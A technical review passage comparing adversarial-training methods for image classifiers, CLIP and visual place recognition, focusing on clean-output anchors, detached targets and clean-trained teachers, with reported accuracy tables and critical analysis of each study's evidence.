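A heavier coupling penalty tends to lower clean accuracy. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at three values of β, the penalty's weight. Raising β from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.51% to 49.88%. PGD training reached 83.00% clean accuracy and 49.12% AutoAttack accuracy. The trend is consistent with the penalty's downward push on the clean output, but measuring how much of the drop in clean accuracy comes from that push would require a run with the clean output detached.

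### Gradients that change from step to step

One argument for using clean images is that adversarial gradients are unstable. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) found an example of this by replacing every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, so a network could fit the training data only by memorising it. With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD training failed to converge. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the number of attack steps or the perturbation budget didn't help.

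To explain this, Dong and colleagues compared the gradient of the clean loss L with the gradient of the adversarial loss J at two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. If a perturbation within the budget ε changes the gradient of L by at most εK, then

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

The extra term appears because the gradient on a perturbed image can differ from the gradient on the clean image by up to εK at each set of weights. When the weights barely move, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the second isn't. A small update can therefore redirect the attack and change the gradient abruptly.

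The inequality gives only an upper limit, so Dong and colleagues also measured the effect. They moved an untrained network's weights a short way in a random direction and made new adversarial examples at each point. The gradient of PGD training changed abruptly even for small moves, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed more smoothly. PGD training's gradients on the same data also varied more in direction from one epoch to the next.

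However, this evidence supports including a clean loss more than it supports using the clean output as the target. PGD training did converge on random labels when Dong and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss, with nothing coupling the clean and adversarial outputs. In TRADES, the clean loss at first had a much larger gradient than the coupling penalty, and the network began to fit the clean images before it became robust. Random labels are also an extreme case, since PGD training fitted the true labels without difficulty.

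### Labels that don't suit the perturbed image

Training with a fixed label pushes the network towards complete certainty about every perturbed image. Some images lie close to another class even before an attack, so such certainty may be the wrong target for their perturbed versions. Dong and colleagues argue that networks eventually memorise these unsuitable labels and that this causes robust overfitting.

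They offer two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting didn't occur at small budgets, where the original labels should fit better. The ranking of training images by adversarial loss was also similar for two separately trained networks (rank correlation 0.85), so an image's difficulty seems to be a property of the data. Neither result shows that the labels cause the overfitting, because a smaller budget makes the whole task easier and an image can be hard for other reasons.

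Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's outputs on each clean image. After every epoch, the average becomes

$$p_i\leftarrow 0.9\,p_i+0.1\,f(x_i)$$

If the average probability of the correct class is 0.6 and the latest output is 0.9, the new average is 0.63. Training still uses the label on the perturbed image but adds a penalty on the squared distance between the network's output for that image and this average. The average is a clean target that changes slowly, and no gradient flows through it.

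Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, take the target from averaged weights instead of averaged outputs. They found that robust networks were less confident on images they misclassified than ordinary networks were, and that their outputs changed less under attack. Their method, ADR, tries to build both properties into the target:

1. The weight average processes the clean image and gives a probability for each class. Dividing the class scores by a temperature above 1 makes these probabilities more even. On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training.
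2. ADR mixes these probabilities, P, with the label, y. The share λ that comes from P rises from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
3. If the weight average prefers a wrong class, ADR reduces the share for that image by the difference between the probability of the preferred class and that of the correct one.

With λᵢ for the adjusted share, the target is

$$\hat y_i=\lambda_i P(x_i)+(1-\lambda_i)\,y_i$$

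Suppose an image shows a cat, but the weight average gives probabilities of 0.5 to dog, 0.3 to cat and 0.2 to horse. If λ is 0.7, ADR subtracts the 0.2 gap between dog and cat, so the weight average's output makes up half of the target and the true label the other half. The target is then 0.65 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.10 for horse. This adjustment always leaves the correct class with the highest probability. ADR uses the same target in the attack and in the weight update.

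The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD, with and without each method. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy during training.

| Method and data | Best, without | Best, with | Final, without | Final, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling, CIFAR-10 | 47.74% | 50.59% | 41.84% | 49.62% |
| Temporal ensembling, SVHN | 46.61% | 51.44% | 38.24% | 50.61% |
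| ADR, CIFAR-10 | 48.81% | 50.38% | 43.19% | 47.18% |
| ADR, CIFAR-100 | 24.95% | 26.87% | 19.66% | 24.23% |
| ADR, Tiny-ImageNet | 18.06% | 19.46% | 15.86% | 18.83% |

Both methods improve the final checkpoint more than the best one, so much of their benefit comes from reducing robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling lowered the final clean accuracy from 84.82% to 82.79%, while ADR raised it from 83.77% to 85.08%.

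Softer labels alone don't explain these gains. Dong and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which moves the same amount of probability away from the correct class for every image. Its final AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.39%, about 5 points below temporal ensembling. Two other methods that smooth the labels or the weights had final accuracies of 49.73% and 49.83%, slightly above temporal ensembling. A target suited to each image seems to help, though it may not matter much whether it comes from a running average of clean outputs.

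ADR also raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 48.17% to 50.40%. TRADES already penalizes differences between the network's clean and adversarial outputs, so the benefit of ADR's softer target doesn't simply duplicate that of the penalty.

### Pan's coupling at the clean input

The methods above train with multi-step attacks. Pan used a clean anchor in single-step training, as the base for resetting the weights to their average. Leaving out the gradual rise in the two penalty weights γ and m, the loss for a batch of B images is

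$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

Here z_c and z_a are an image's raw class scores before and after the attack, and Z_c and Z_a contain the scores for the whole batch. The middle term is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the difference between Z_c and Z_a. The last term links the two outputs of each image. Like TRADES, this loss uses the label only on clean images and doesn't detach the clean output.

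For a given total size, the nuclear term penalises differences spread over many directions more than differences concentrated in a few, although Pan describes it as a penalty on concentration. For example, if two images each have a difference of length 1, the nuclear norm is 2 when the differences are perpendicular and about 1.41 when they point the same way.

Pan argues for measuring the differences from the clean image because the label belongs to that image and the image doesn't change with the weights. The training attack starts at a random point where every pixel value is 4/255 higher or lower. A penalty measured from that point would reward the network for flattening its output along the exact step the attack takes, which could keep the attack from finding harmful perturbations. Pan also argues that the clean reference is statistically independent of the current weights, but this is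 true at most of the image's position, because the output z_c changes with every update.

The reported results don't clearly support Pan's claim that anchoring at the attack's starting point destroys the robust region. The one run listed with that anchor reached 49.85% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.19% for the full method with the same seed. Three runs with a strong coupling weight and no separate pass on the clean image did fail, with accuracies between 5% and 8%. But Pan doesn't say which anchor those runs used, so the strong coupling could have caused the failure.

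The clean anchor makes training slower. Each update needs three forward passes, on the attack's starting point, the perturbed image and the clean image. A full run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best two-pass fast methods and about 2 hours for PGD training. Pan tried to avoid the third pass and considers every attempt a failure, yet one faster version reached 49.92%, about 0.3 points from the full method. Each was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

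The strength of the coupling matters more. On CIFAR-100, three runs without the nuclear term averaged 25.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best combination of weights reached 27.15%. Raising the nuclear weight to the value that worked on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 11.20%. The same value gave 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet.

A clean anchor also didn't prevent catastrophic overfitting, which ruined half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs without the reset. Clean accuracy rose above 92% in those runs, compared with about 80% in the runs that avoided it. This can happen because an anchor corrects only the perturbed outputs that the training attack finds. In the earlier one-direction example, the margin is the same at the clean image and at the end of the FGSM step, so a penalty on the difference between these two points is zero, although the network misclassifies the image in between.

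### A detached target in a vision-language model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, use a stop-gradient on the clean output. They work with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Training leaves CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts only small added components that let the image and text descriptions influence each other.

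Their loss has three terms: the label loss on the perturbed image, a penalty if the correct class doesn't lead the others by a set margin, and a KL penalty that pulls the perturbed output towards the detached clean output. The stop-gradient applies only during training, so it doesn't hide gradients from an attacker. Liu and colleagues also use the name "semantic anchor", but for the text "a photo of a [class]" from which their method starts.

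On DTD, a collection of texture photographs, the label loss alone gave 60.87% clean accuracy and 53.55% robust accuracy. Adding the KL penalty with the clean target hardly changed robust accuracy, while adding the margin penalty raised it to 57.10%. All three terms together gave 62.88% clean and 57.57% robust accuracy, so adding the clean target to the margin penalty raised robust accuracy by at most about half a point. Liu and colleagues conclude that the margin penalty provides most of the robustness and that the clean target restores some lost clean accuracy.

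Even this small effect is uncertain, because the test attack was too weak. The system averages its predictions over randomly altered copies of each image, so an attacker needs to average the gradients over several random draws. When Liu and colleagues did this with four draws at each step, robust accuracy fell from 57.57% to 19.28% on DTD and from 92.01% to 60.37% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects. They didn't use this stronger attack to repeat their comparison of the loss terms.

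### Inverse adversarial examples

A clean output is a poor target when the network misclassifies the clean image. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) proposed a different reference point, the inverse adversarial example. An ordinary attack raises the loss, but theirs searches the neighbourhood of the image for the point where the correct label is most likely:

$$x_{\text{inv}}=x+\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

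Training then encourages similar outputs on the adversarial example and this inverse example. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 on the clean image. Using only that output as the target teaches the network to misclassify the perturbed image too. An inverse perturbation might raise the probability to 0.7, so that the target favors the correct class.

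The method reportedly improves both robust and clean accuracy. A universal version, which uses a perturbation shared by many images, improved single-step training with little computation.

But an inverse example, unlike the clean image, moves whenever the weights change, so it isn't a fixed reference point. It also makes the network as confident as possible, which brings the target closer to the fixed label. If overconfident targets cause robust overfitting, which is the premise of temporal ensembling and ADR, inverse examples could bring it back. ADR keeps the correct class on top more directly, by mixing enough of the label into the target.

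### A method that subtracts the clean gradient

Zhou and Pei (2025) note in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* that studies disagree about whether clean training helps adversarial training. Many methods add a clean loss to the adversarial loss with a fixed weight. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) describes how the gradients of these two losses can conflict. ExGrad allows the weight of the clean gradient to be negative.

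For each batch, ExGrad does the following:

1. It computes three gradients. One comes from the clean loss, one from the loss on PGD-10 examples, and one from the loss on the same examples after a small harmful shift of the weights, as in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).
2. It takes a small trial step along each gradient, measures how the margins on the adversarial examples change, and undoes the step.
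3. It finds the combination of the three gradients that should improve these margins most, with more weight on images whose margins are small or negative.
4. It updates the weights once with the combined gradient.

The three coefficients must satisfy

$$\beta_{\text{clean}}+\beta_{\text{adv}}+\beta_{\text{awp}}=1,\qquad \sqrt{\beta_{\text{clean}}^2+\beta_{\text{adv}}^2+\beta_{\text{awp}}^2}\le R$$

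where R limits how unequal they can be. At R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was already negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and this share soon approached 100%.

The constraints limit how much of the clean gradient ExGrad can subtract. At R = 1, the clean coefficient can't go below −0.333, which it reaches when the other two coefficients are 0.667 each. Its average at the best checkpoints was −0.326, so the solver subtracted almost as much as it could. Because the coefficients add up to 1, subtracting the clean gradient also gives the two adversarial gradients more weight. The solver's objective is only to improve margins on adversarial examples, so it doesn't protect clean accuracy.

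The next table compares ExGrad with AWP for a wide residual network at 8/255. The second column follows from the constraints, and the accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Data and method | Lowest possible clean coefficient | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AWP | – | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| CIFAR-10, ExGrad, R = 0.8 | −0.12 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ExGrad, R = 1.0 | −0.33 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
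| CIFAR-10, ExGrad, R = 1.2 | −0.53 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | – | 53.96% | 31.28% | 25.78% |
| CIFAR-100, ExGrad, R = 0.8 | −0.12 | 57.80% | 32.71% | 27.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ExGrad, R = 1.0 | −0.33 | 54.32% | 32.99% | 27.63% |
| CIFAR-100, ExGrad, R = 1.2 | −0.53 | 50.70% | 32.49% | 26.77% |

On CIFAR-10, allowing more subtraction raised accuracy under PGD-20 but lowered it under AutoAttack. At R = 1.2, accuracy under the two attacks differed by more than 9 points, compared with 5.4 for AWP. The solver measures margins on PGD examples, so it may favour updates that work mainly against PGD. On CIFAR-100, ExGrad improved on AWP under AutoAttack at every R. Ye and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which inflates the figures somewhat for all methods.

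The improvement over AWP doesn't show that subtraction helps, because AWP uses only one of the three gradients. Ye and colleagues tested subtraction separately on CIFAR-10 by fixing the clean coefficient and letting the solver set the other two.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

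Changing the coefficient from 0 to −0.2 raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. Ye and colleagues don't report AutoAttack accuracies for this experiment. In their main CIFAR-10 results, larger negative coefficients came with lower AutoAttack accuracy, so the gain may not hold under a stronger attack.

### Whether ExGrad contradicts the clean anchor

Training can still improve the network's answers on clean images when ExGrad's clean coefficient is negative, because the adversarial gradients usually improve those answers too. ExGrad's result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with methods that rely on clean images. Suppose that the clean coefficient is −0.3 and the two adversarial coefficients add up to 1.3. If each adversarial gradient has a component along the clean gradient that is half as long as the clean gradient, the total along that direction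 is −0.3 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. The update lowers the clean loss at about a third of the rate of a pure clean update.

Ye and colleagues measured this total over the last 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. It averaged 0.73 at R = 0.8, 0.27 at R = 1.0 and 0.15 at R = 1.2. It was never negative at R = 0.8, but negative in 22% of batches at R = 1.2. ExGrad therefore usually slows the fitting of clean images rather than reversing it.

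A detached clean target doesn't conflict with ExGrad either, because it sends no gradient through the clean output. Temporal ensembling and ADR train on perturbed images and use the clean output only to set the target. ExGrad uses fixed labels throughout, so its results don't show whether those labels are good targets.

TRADES and Pan's method both add the clean loss with a positive weight, which makes the conflict look more serious, but their coupling penalties also act on the clean output. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the clean loss pushed the clean score up by 0.10 and the TRADES penalty pushed it down by 0.97. TRADES can thus restrain confidence on clean images despite the positive weight, much as ExGrad does by subtraction.

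In TRADES and Pan's method, the clean loss is the only term that contains the label, so without it nothing would train the network to prefer the correct class. In ExGrad, both adversarial losses also contain the label, so the clean loss adds little. ExGrad reached 56.44% accuracy under PGD-20 when Ye and colleagues set the clean coefficient to zero, and 56.39% when they kept the clean gradient and removed the ordinary adversarial gradient instead.

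Pan and ExGrad still differ on how strongly to fit clean images once the perturbed images have their own labels. Their experiments can't resolve this, because Pan trained with a single-step attack and ExGrad with PGD-10, and they used different networks. A fairer test would add a detached clean target to ExGrad's adversarial losses and vary the clean coefficient again, this time under AutoAttack.

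## Using a separate clean-trained model as the target

A clean anchor can also come from a second network trained on unperturbed images. This teacher, or guide, processes the clean image, and the network being trained (the student) is trained to give a similar output on the perturbed version. If the teacher is frozen, its output on a given image never changes, so the target can't drift. But the teacher wasn't trained to resist attacks, and matching it may require outputs that no robust network can give.

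### A frozen teacher and a teacher trained alongside

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, wrote a loss for each kind of teacher. With a frozen teacher g, a student f and a PGD example x′ made from image x, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_\theta(x')-g(x)\big\|^2$$

where both outputs are raw class scores. When the teacher trains alongside the student and has weights φ of its own, the loss becomes

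$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|f_\theta(x')-g_\phi(x)\big\|^2+\mathrm{CE}\big(g_\phi(x),y\big)\Big]$$

The cross-entropy term keeps the teacher accurate on clean images. The squared distance moves the student's and teacher's scores towards each other. The label affects the student only through the teacher and the attack.

Suppose that two images are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same perturbed image, and that a frozen teacher gives them scores of +4 and −4. The student has only one output for the shared image. The best compromise is 0, which leaves a squared error of 16 for each. A teacher that trains alongside can move its scores to +1 and −1, which reduces the error to 1. In general, the average worst-case loss on such a pair is at least

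$$\tfrac14\,\big\|g(x_1)-g(x_2)\big\|^2$$

Such pairs may be rare among photographs, but a small network could fail to match a teacher well before doing so becomes impossible.

Cui and colleagues preferred to train the teacher alongside the robust model, because a fully trained clean network may not have the best decision boundary for robustness. On CIFAR-10, their method, LBGAT, reached 88.22% clean accuracy and 57.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD. PGD training reached 86.82% and 52.87%, and TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61%.

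### Clean accuracy in place recognition

A frozen teacher suits fine-tuning because the original model is already good on clean images. *Robust CLIP* (2024) uses one to make CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, robust. Its method, FARE, needs no labels. It trains the encoder to keep the features of a perturbed image close to those the original encoder gives the clean image. The allowed perturbations include a perturbation of zero, so if the worst-case loss is small, the clean features have hardly changed either. Systems built on CLIP can then use the new encoder without retraining.

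Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, applied the same anchor to models that determine a camera's location. Such a model converts a photograph into a descriptor, which is a unit-length vector, and finds the nearest descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. Recall is the share of photographs for which the nearest match shows the right place. The attacker knows the model and the database but can change only the new photograph. An attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the recall of two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, to at most 0.2% on four test collections.

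The fine-tuning loss has three terms:

$$L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{rank}}\big(f_\theta(x')\big)+\big\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\big\|^2$$

The first is the model's original training loss, computed on clean images. The second requires the perturbed photograph to be closer to another photograph of the same place than to the five nearest photographs of other places. Kira and colleagues chose the hardest match, which is the photograph of the same place with the most distant descriptor. The third is the anchor, where f₀ is the frozen pretrained model. The training attack took five steps at a budget that rose to 4/255.

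The comparison run used plain adversarial training with the same attack and schedule, but without the anchor and with a simpler ranking loss. Robust recall was measured on validation data as the average at 2/255 and 4/255. The largest acceptable drop in clean recall, 5 points, was set before any experiments.

| Validation result | SuperVLAD, anchored | SuperVLAD, plain | BoQ, anchored | BoQ, plain |
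|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recall lost after three epochs | 2.2 points | 9.5 points | 1.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Best robust recall within a 5-point loss | 47.3% | no checkpoint | 55.3% | no checkpoint |
| Best robust recall within a 10-point loss | 47.3% | 21.7% | 55.3% | 28.7% |
| Best robust recall at any loss | 47.3% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 58.3% |

The anchored models reached their best robust recall at a clean loss of 4.6 points for SuperVLAD and 4.7 for BoQ. Plain training didn't exceed that recall until its clean losses reached 14.3 and 13.0 points, about three times as much. BoQ is a useful check because Kira and colleagues chose all their settings on SuperVLAD and didn't adjust them for BoQ.

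The two methods also differ in their ranking loss, so the anchor's effect has to be measured in a separate run. This SuperVLAD run had no anchor and used the easiest match instead of the hardest, so it is best compared with an anchored run that also used the easiest match. Robust recall on the validation data was 50.8% without the anchor and 42.1% with it, but the unanchored run lost 11.1 points of clean recall and none of its checkpoints stayed within the limit. On test data from MSLS, a collection of street photographs, removing the anchor lowered clean recall from 60.4% to 50.0% and raised recall at 4/255 from 10.3% to 19.8%.

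In Kira and colleagues' measurements, the most robust model was the one without an anchor. Robustness therefore still competes with preserving the pretrained model, although the researchers write that the anchor makes them the same goal. The anchor clearly improves clean recall and gives more robustness for a small loss in clean performance.

Even this benefit depends on the data. With the anchor, SuperVLAD's clean performance fell by 1.6 points on Pitts30k and 9.4 on MSLS, but by 21.1 on SPED and 17.0 on Nordland, where the seasons and lighting differ most from the training data. Fine-tuning without attacks lowered it by only 1.8 points on SPED and 6.5 on Nordland, so most of the drop on those two collections came from training for robustness. Plain adversarial training lowered it even more, by 26.9 and 34.9 points. The anchor compares outputs only on training photographs, and the training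 loss does not constrain them on other images.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found a similar limit in CLIP. They replaced the original encoder's layers, one after another, with those of an encoder fine-tuned with FARE on ImageNet. On Caltech256 at 4/255, replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. Replacing later layers added little. On flower photographs, which were not in the fine-tuning data, replacing more of the deeper layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

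This suggests that anchored fine-tuning changes more of the network than robustness requires. Nie and colleagues instead froze all of CLIP's weights, blurred the input slightly and added a fixed component to the first attention block. Averaged over 16 datasets, their method's clean accuracy was 10.8 points higher than FARE's, and its robust accuracy was 4.4 points higher. It used about 2,000 training images, compared with 1.28 million for FARE.

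### Stability on unlabelled images

Because a frozen teacher supplies its own targets, it can also guide training on new, unlabelled images. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, studied this for a pretrained classifier with no robustness that has to work on images of a different quality. The teacher and the student both start as copies of this classifier. If q(x) is the teacher's output on the clean image, the loss of their method, TgRA, is

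$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

They compared it with a version of TRADES in which the teacher replaces the label in the first term but the second term still uses the student's own clean output:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Bianchettin and colleagues argue that the second loss is less stable for the following reasons:

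1. At the start, the student's clean output is almost the same as the teacher's, so the first term is close to its minimum and has almost no gradient.
2. The student isn't robust, so the attack changes its output greatly and the second term is large.
3. As in ordinary TRADES, part of the second term's gradient moves the clean output towards the perturbed one. Little resists this at first, so the clean output gets worse, and with it the target for the next update.
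4. In TgRA, the target comes from the teacher, so this part of the gradient doesn't exist. A larger β increases only the pull on the perturbed output.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after both methods adapted a wide residual network. The strong shift adds noise, blur and colour changes to the images used for adaptation and testing.

| Images for adaptation | β | TgRA, clean | TgRA, PGD-20 | TRADES version, clean | TRADES version, PGD-20 |
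|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, no shift | 6 | 88.22% | 46.39% | 79.06% | 45.50% |
| Training set, no shift | 12 | 87.89% | 47.47% | 66.65% | 39.32% |
| Training set, strong shift | 6 | 64.19% | 33.18% | 56.64% | 26.74% |
| Training set, strong shift | 12 | 63.16% | 34.18% | 46.70% | 23.28% |
| Half the test set, no shift | 6 | 73.46% | 28.54% | 66.42% | 13.70% |
| Half the test set, no shift | 12 | 74.20% | 32.24% | 47.72% | 16.10% |

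Doubling β hardly changed TgRA's clean accuracy but lowered the TRADES version's by 10 to 19 points. The TRADES version also lost more clean accuracy in the first epochs and recovered more slowly. These results measure stability only indirectly, because Bianchettin and colleagues derived the gradients but didn't measure how much they varied during training.

The comparison also combines two changes, because TgRA both removes the gradient through the target and makes the target independent of the student's weights. Training with a stop-gradient on the student's own clean output would remove only the gradient, which would show whether a separate teacher is necessary.

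The teacher isn't completely frozen either, because its normalisation layers adapt to the new images. This improves its clean predictions, but the stability argument assumes that its output is fixed. In the first four rows, the images also come from the set on which the classifier was originally trained with labels, so the teacher's predictions for them are probably close to the true labels. The last two rows avoid this by using 5,000 test images for adaptation and the rest for testing. TgRA's robust accuracy is 15 to 18 points lower in these rows, but its lead over the TRADES version is larger.

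TgRA's advantage was smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, a budget of 2/255 and β = 6, both methods had 64% clean accuracy, and TgRA had 33.88% robust accuracy, compared with 29.60% for the other method. With a vision transformer, TgRA's accuracy was almost 5 points higher on clean images but 0.7 points lower under attack.

TgRA also did better than several methods that used the true labels. After adaptation on half of the unshifted test set, it reached 32.28% accuracy under PGD-20, while the best of four labelled methods reached 25.54%. This comparison may favour TgRA, because its reported scores on the shifted images match the runs with β = 12, the most robust of the four values tried, whereas labelled TRADES used only β = 6.

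### A less accurate guide

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, observed that when the squared distance in LBGAT could change the guide as well as the student, the guide had lower clean accuracy but the student was more robust, even though a less accurate teacher might be expected to help less.

They therefore added a term that pulls the guide further towards the student:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{sg}\big(f_\theta(x')\big)-g_\phi(x)\big\|^2$$

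The stop-gradient (sg) is on the student's perturbed output, so this term changes only the guide, the reverse of a detached clean target.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.23% to 53.59%, or to 53.87% with the square root of the squared distance. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 27.16% to at most 27.79%. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.50% to 53.71%, but at λ = 3 it fell to 53.49%. Liu and colleagues explain that a guide too similar to the student can no longer guide it. Their tables don't include the student's clean accuracy, so part of the gain could have come from lowering it.

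The experiment doesn't show that the guide's mistakes are useful, because easier targets could also explain the gain. The added term lowers the guide's accuracy, but it also brings the guide's outputs closer to those the student can produce under attack. Softening the guide's outputs with a temperature, as ADR does, could separate the two explanations, since it leaves the guide's predicted classes unchanged.

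Another paper by the same group suggests that low accuracy isn't necessary. In *D2R*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a KL divergence between the guide's clean output and the student's perturbed output, and a term comparing the two networks on clean images. They report that the guide's clean accuracy and the student's robustness both rose. They also compared two ResNet-18 guides and found that the one trained alongside the student gave more robustness under PGD-20 than the one trained beforehand.

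### Teachers that are too hard to follow

Studies also disagree more directly about whether clean teachers help. Cui and colleagues found that a clean teacher helped, while the methods ARD, IAD and RSLAD use robust teachers because clean ones had given poor results. In their 2025 review, Zhou and Pei suggest that both findings can be right, because a clean teacher gives correct guidance that may be too difficult for a small student to learn from.

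They tested this by giving five methods a clean teacher and training two networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10. The LTD method softens a clean teacher's outputs. The first row is ordinary PGD training without a teacher.

| Method | Wide network, clean | Wide network, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 86.84% | 56.83% | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% | 58.22% | 80.11% | 48.60% |
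| IAD | 87.65% | 60.65% | 79.82% | 49.71% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% | 60.46% | 86.93% | 46.00% |
| LTD | 84.42% | 58.80% | 80.85% | 50.80% |
| LBGAT | 88.70% | 59.64% | 77.85% | 45.80% |

All five methods made the wide network more robust and the ResNet-18 less robust. Zhou and Pei write that clean accuracy followed the same pattern, but LTD lowered it in the wide network and RSLAD raised it in the ResNet-18.

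Zhou and Pei explain the correct guidance using images that show one or both of two features of a class, such as a car's wheels and its headlights. Suppose that 60% of images show both features, 20% only the first and 20% only the second, and that the network has already learned the first. In clean training, learning the second feature helps because the network needs it to classify the last 20% of images. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature also gives the attacker something else to attack. In Zhou and Pei's illustrative figures, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to 0.20 on the images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 on those that show both. The average over all images falls from 0.42 to 0.27, so adversarial training does not push the network to learn the feature. Training on a clean teacher's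 outputs, which reflect both features, could do so.

Zhou and Pei make the teacher easier to follow by starting the student from the teacher's weights and dividing the teacher's class scores by a temperature of 5. For two classes whose scores differ by 8, the division lowers the teacher's confidence from 99.97% to 83%. They also add a coupling penalty on the student's outputs.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this method reached 83.45% clean accuracy and 51.87% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.92% and 43.77% for PGD training and 82.40% and 48.72% for TRADES. Softening the teacher's outputs by raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 53.40% to 56.81%. Without the teacher's term, accuracy was 55.34%, so the unsoftened teacher was worse than none, although Zhou and Pei don't say what replaced the term in that run. A frozen clean teacher can therefore help even a small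 network if its targets are soft enough.

### Stronger attacks and larger budgets

A clean teacher's apparent benefit to robustness depends on the test attack. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, LBGAT reached 57.55% accuracy under PGD, about a point higher than TRADES. *D2R* reports the same clean accuracy for LBGAT as those experiments, 88.22%, but only 52.23% under AutoAttack. TRADES has 85.72% clean accuracy and 53.40% under AutoAttack, so LBGAT is better only on clean accuracy in these results.

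Stronger guidance reduces this advantage. The full D2R method, which also uses the guide to make the adversarial examples, raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.23% to 54.65% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.22% to 85.68%. On CIFAR-100, both improved slightly, to 61.72% clean accuracy and 29.61% under AutoAttack. The D2R paper lists the LBGAT baseline on CIFAR-100 at 29.33% under AutoAttack, whereas *AdaGAT* lists it at 27.16%. This difference between two papers from the same group is larger than the gain either reports over LBGAT on that dataset.

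For place recognition, Kira and colleagues varied the search and the budget. On SuperVLAD, a 100-step attack that adapts its step size gave recall within 0.4 points of a 20-step attack at 4/255. On MSLS, using 500 steps or three random starts changed nothing. These results make gradient masking unlikely, though Kira and colleagues ran these checks only on SuperVLAD and didn't try gradient-free attacks.

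A larger budget made much more difference. The next table shows recall averaged over the four test collections. The plain-training results are from the most robust checkpoint, regardless of clean loss.

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, pretrained | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SuperVLAD, anchored | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| SuperVLAD, plain | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| BoQ, pretrained | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
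| BoQ, anchored | 74.3% | 49.8% | 26.0% |
| BoQ, plain | 63.4% | 47.2% | 31.6% |

The anchored and plain models were about equally robust at 2/255, but the plain ones were 6 to 9 points better at 4/255. At 8/255, twice the training budget, recall ranged from 0.0% to 6.4% for the anchored models and from 0.4% to 31.0% for the plain ones. This may be because the pretrained descriptor relies on details that larger perturbations can erase. The anchor keeps the model close to that descriptor, while plain training allows the model to stop relying on those details, though this lowers clean recall.

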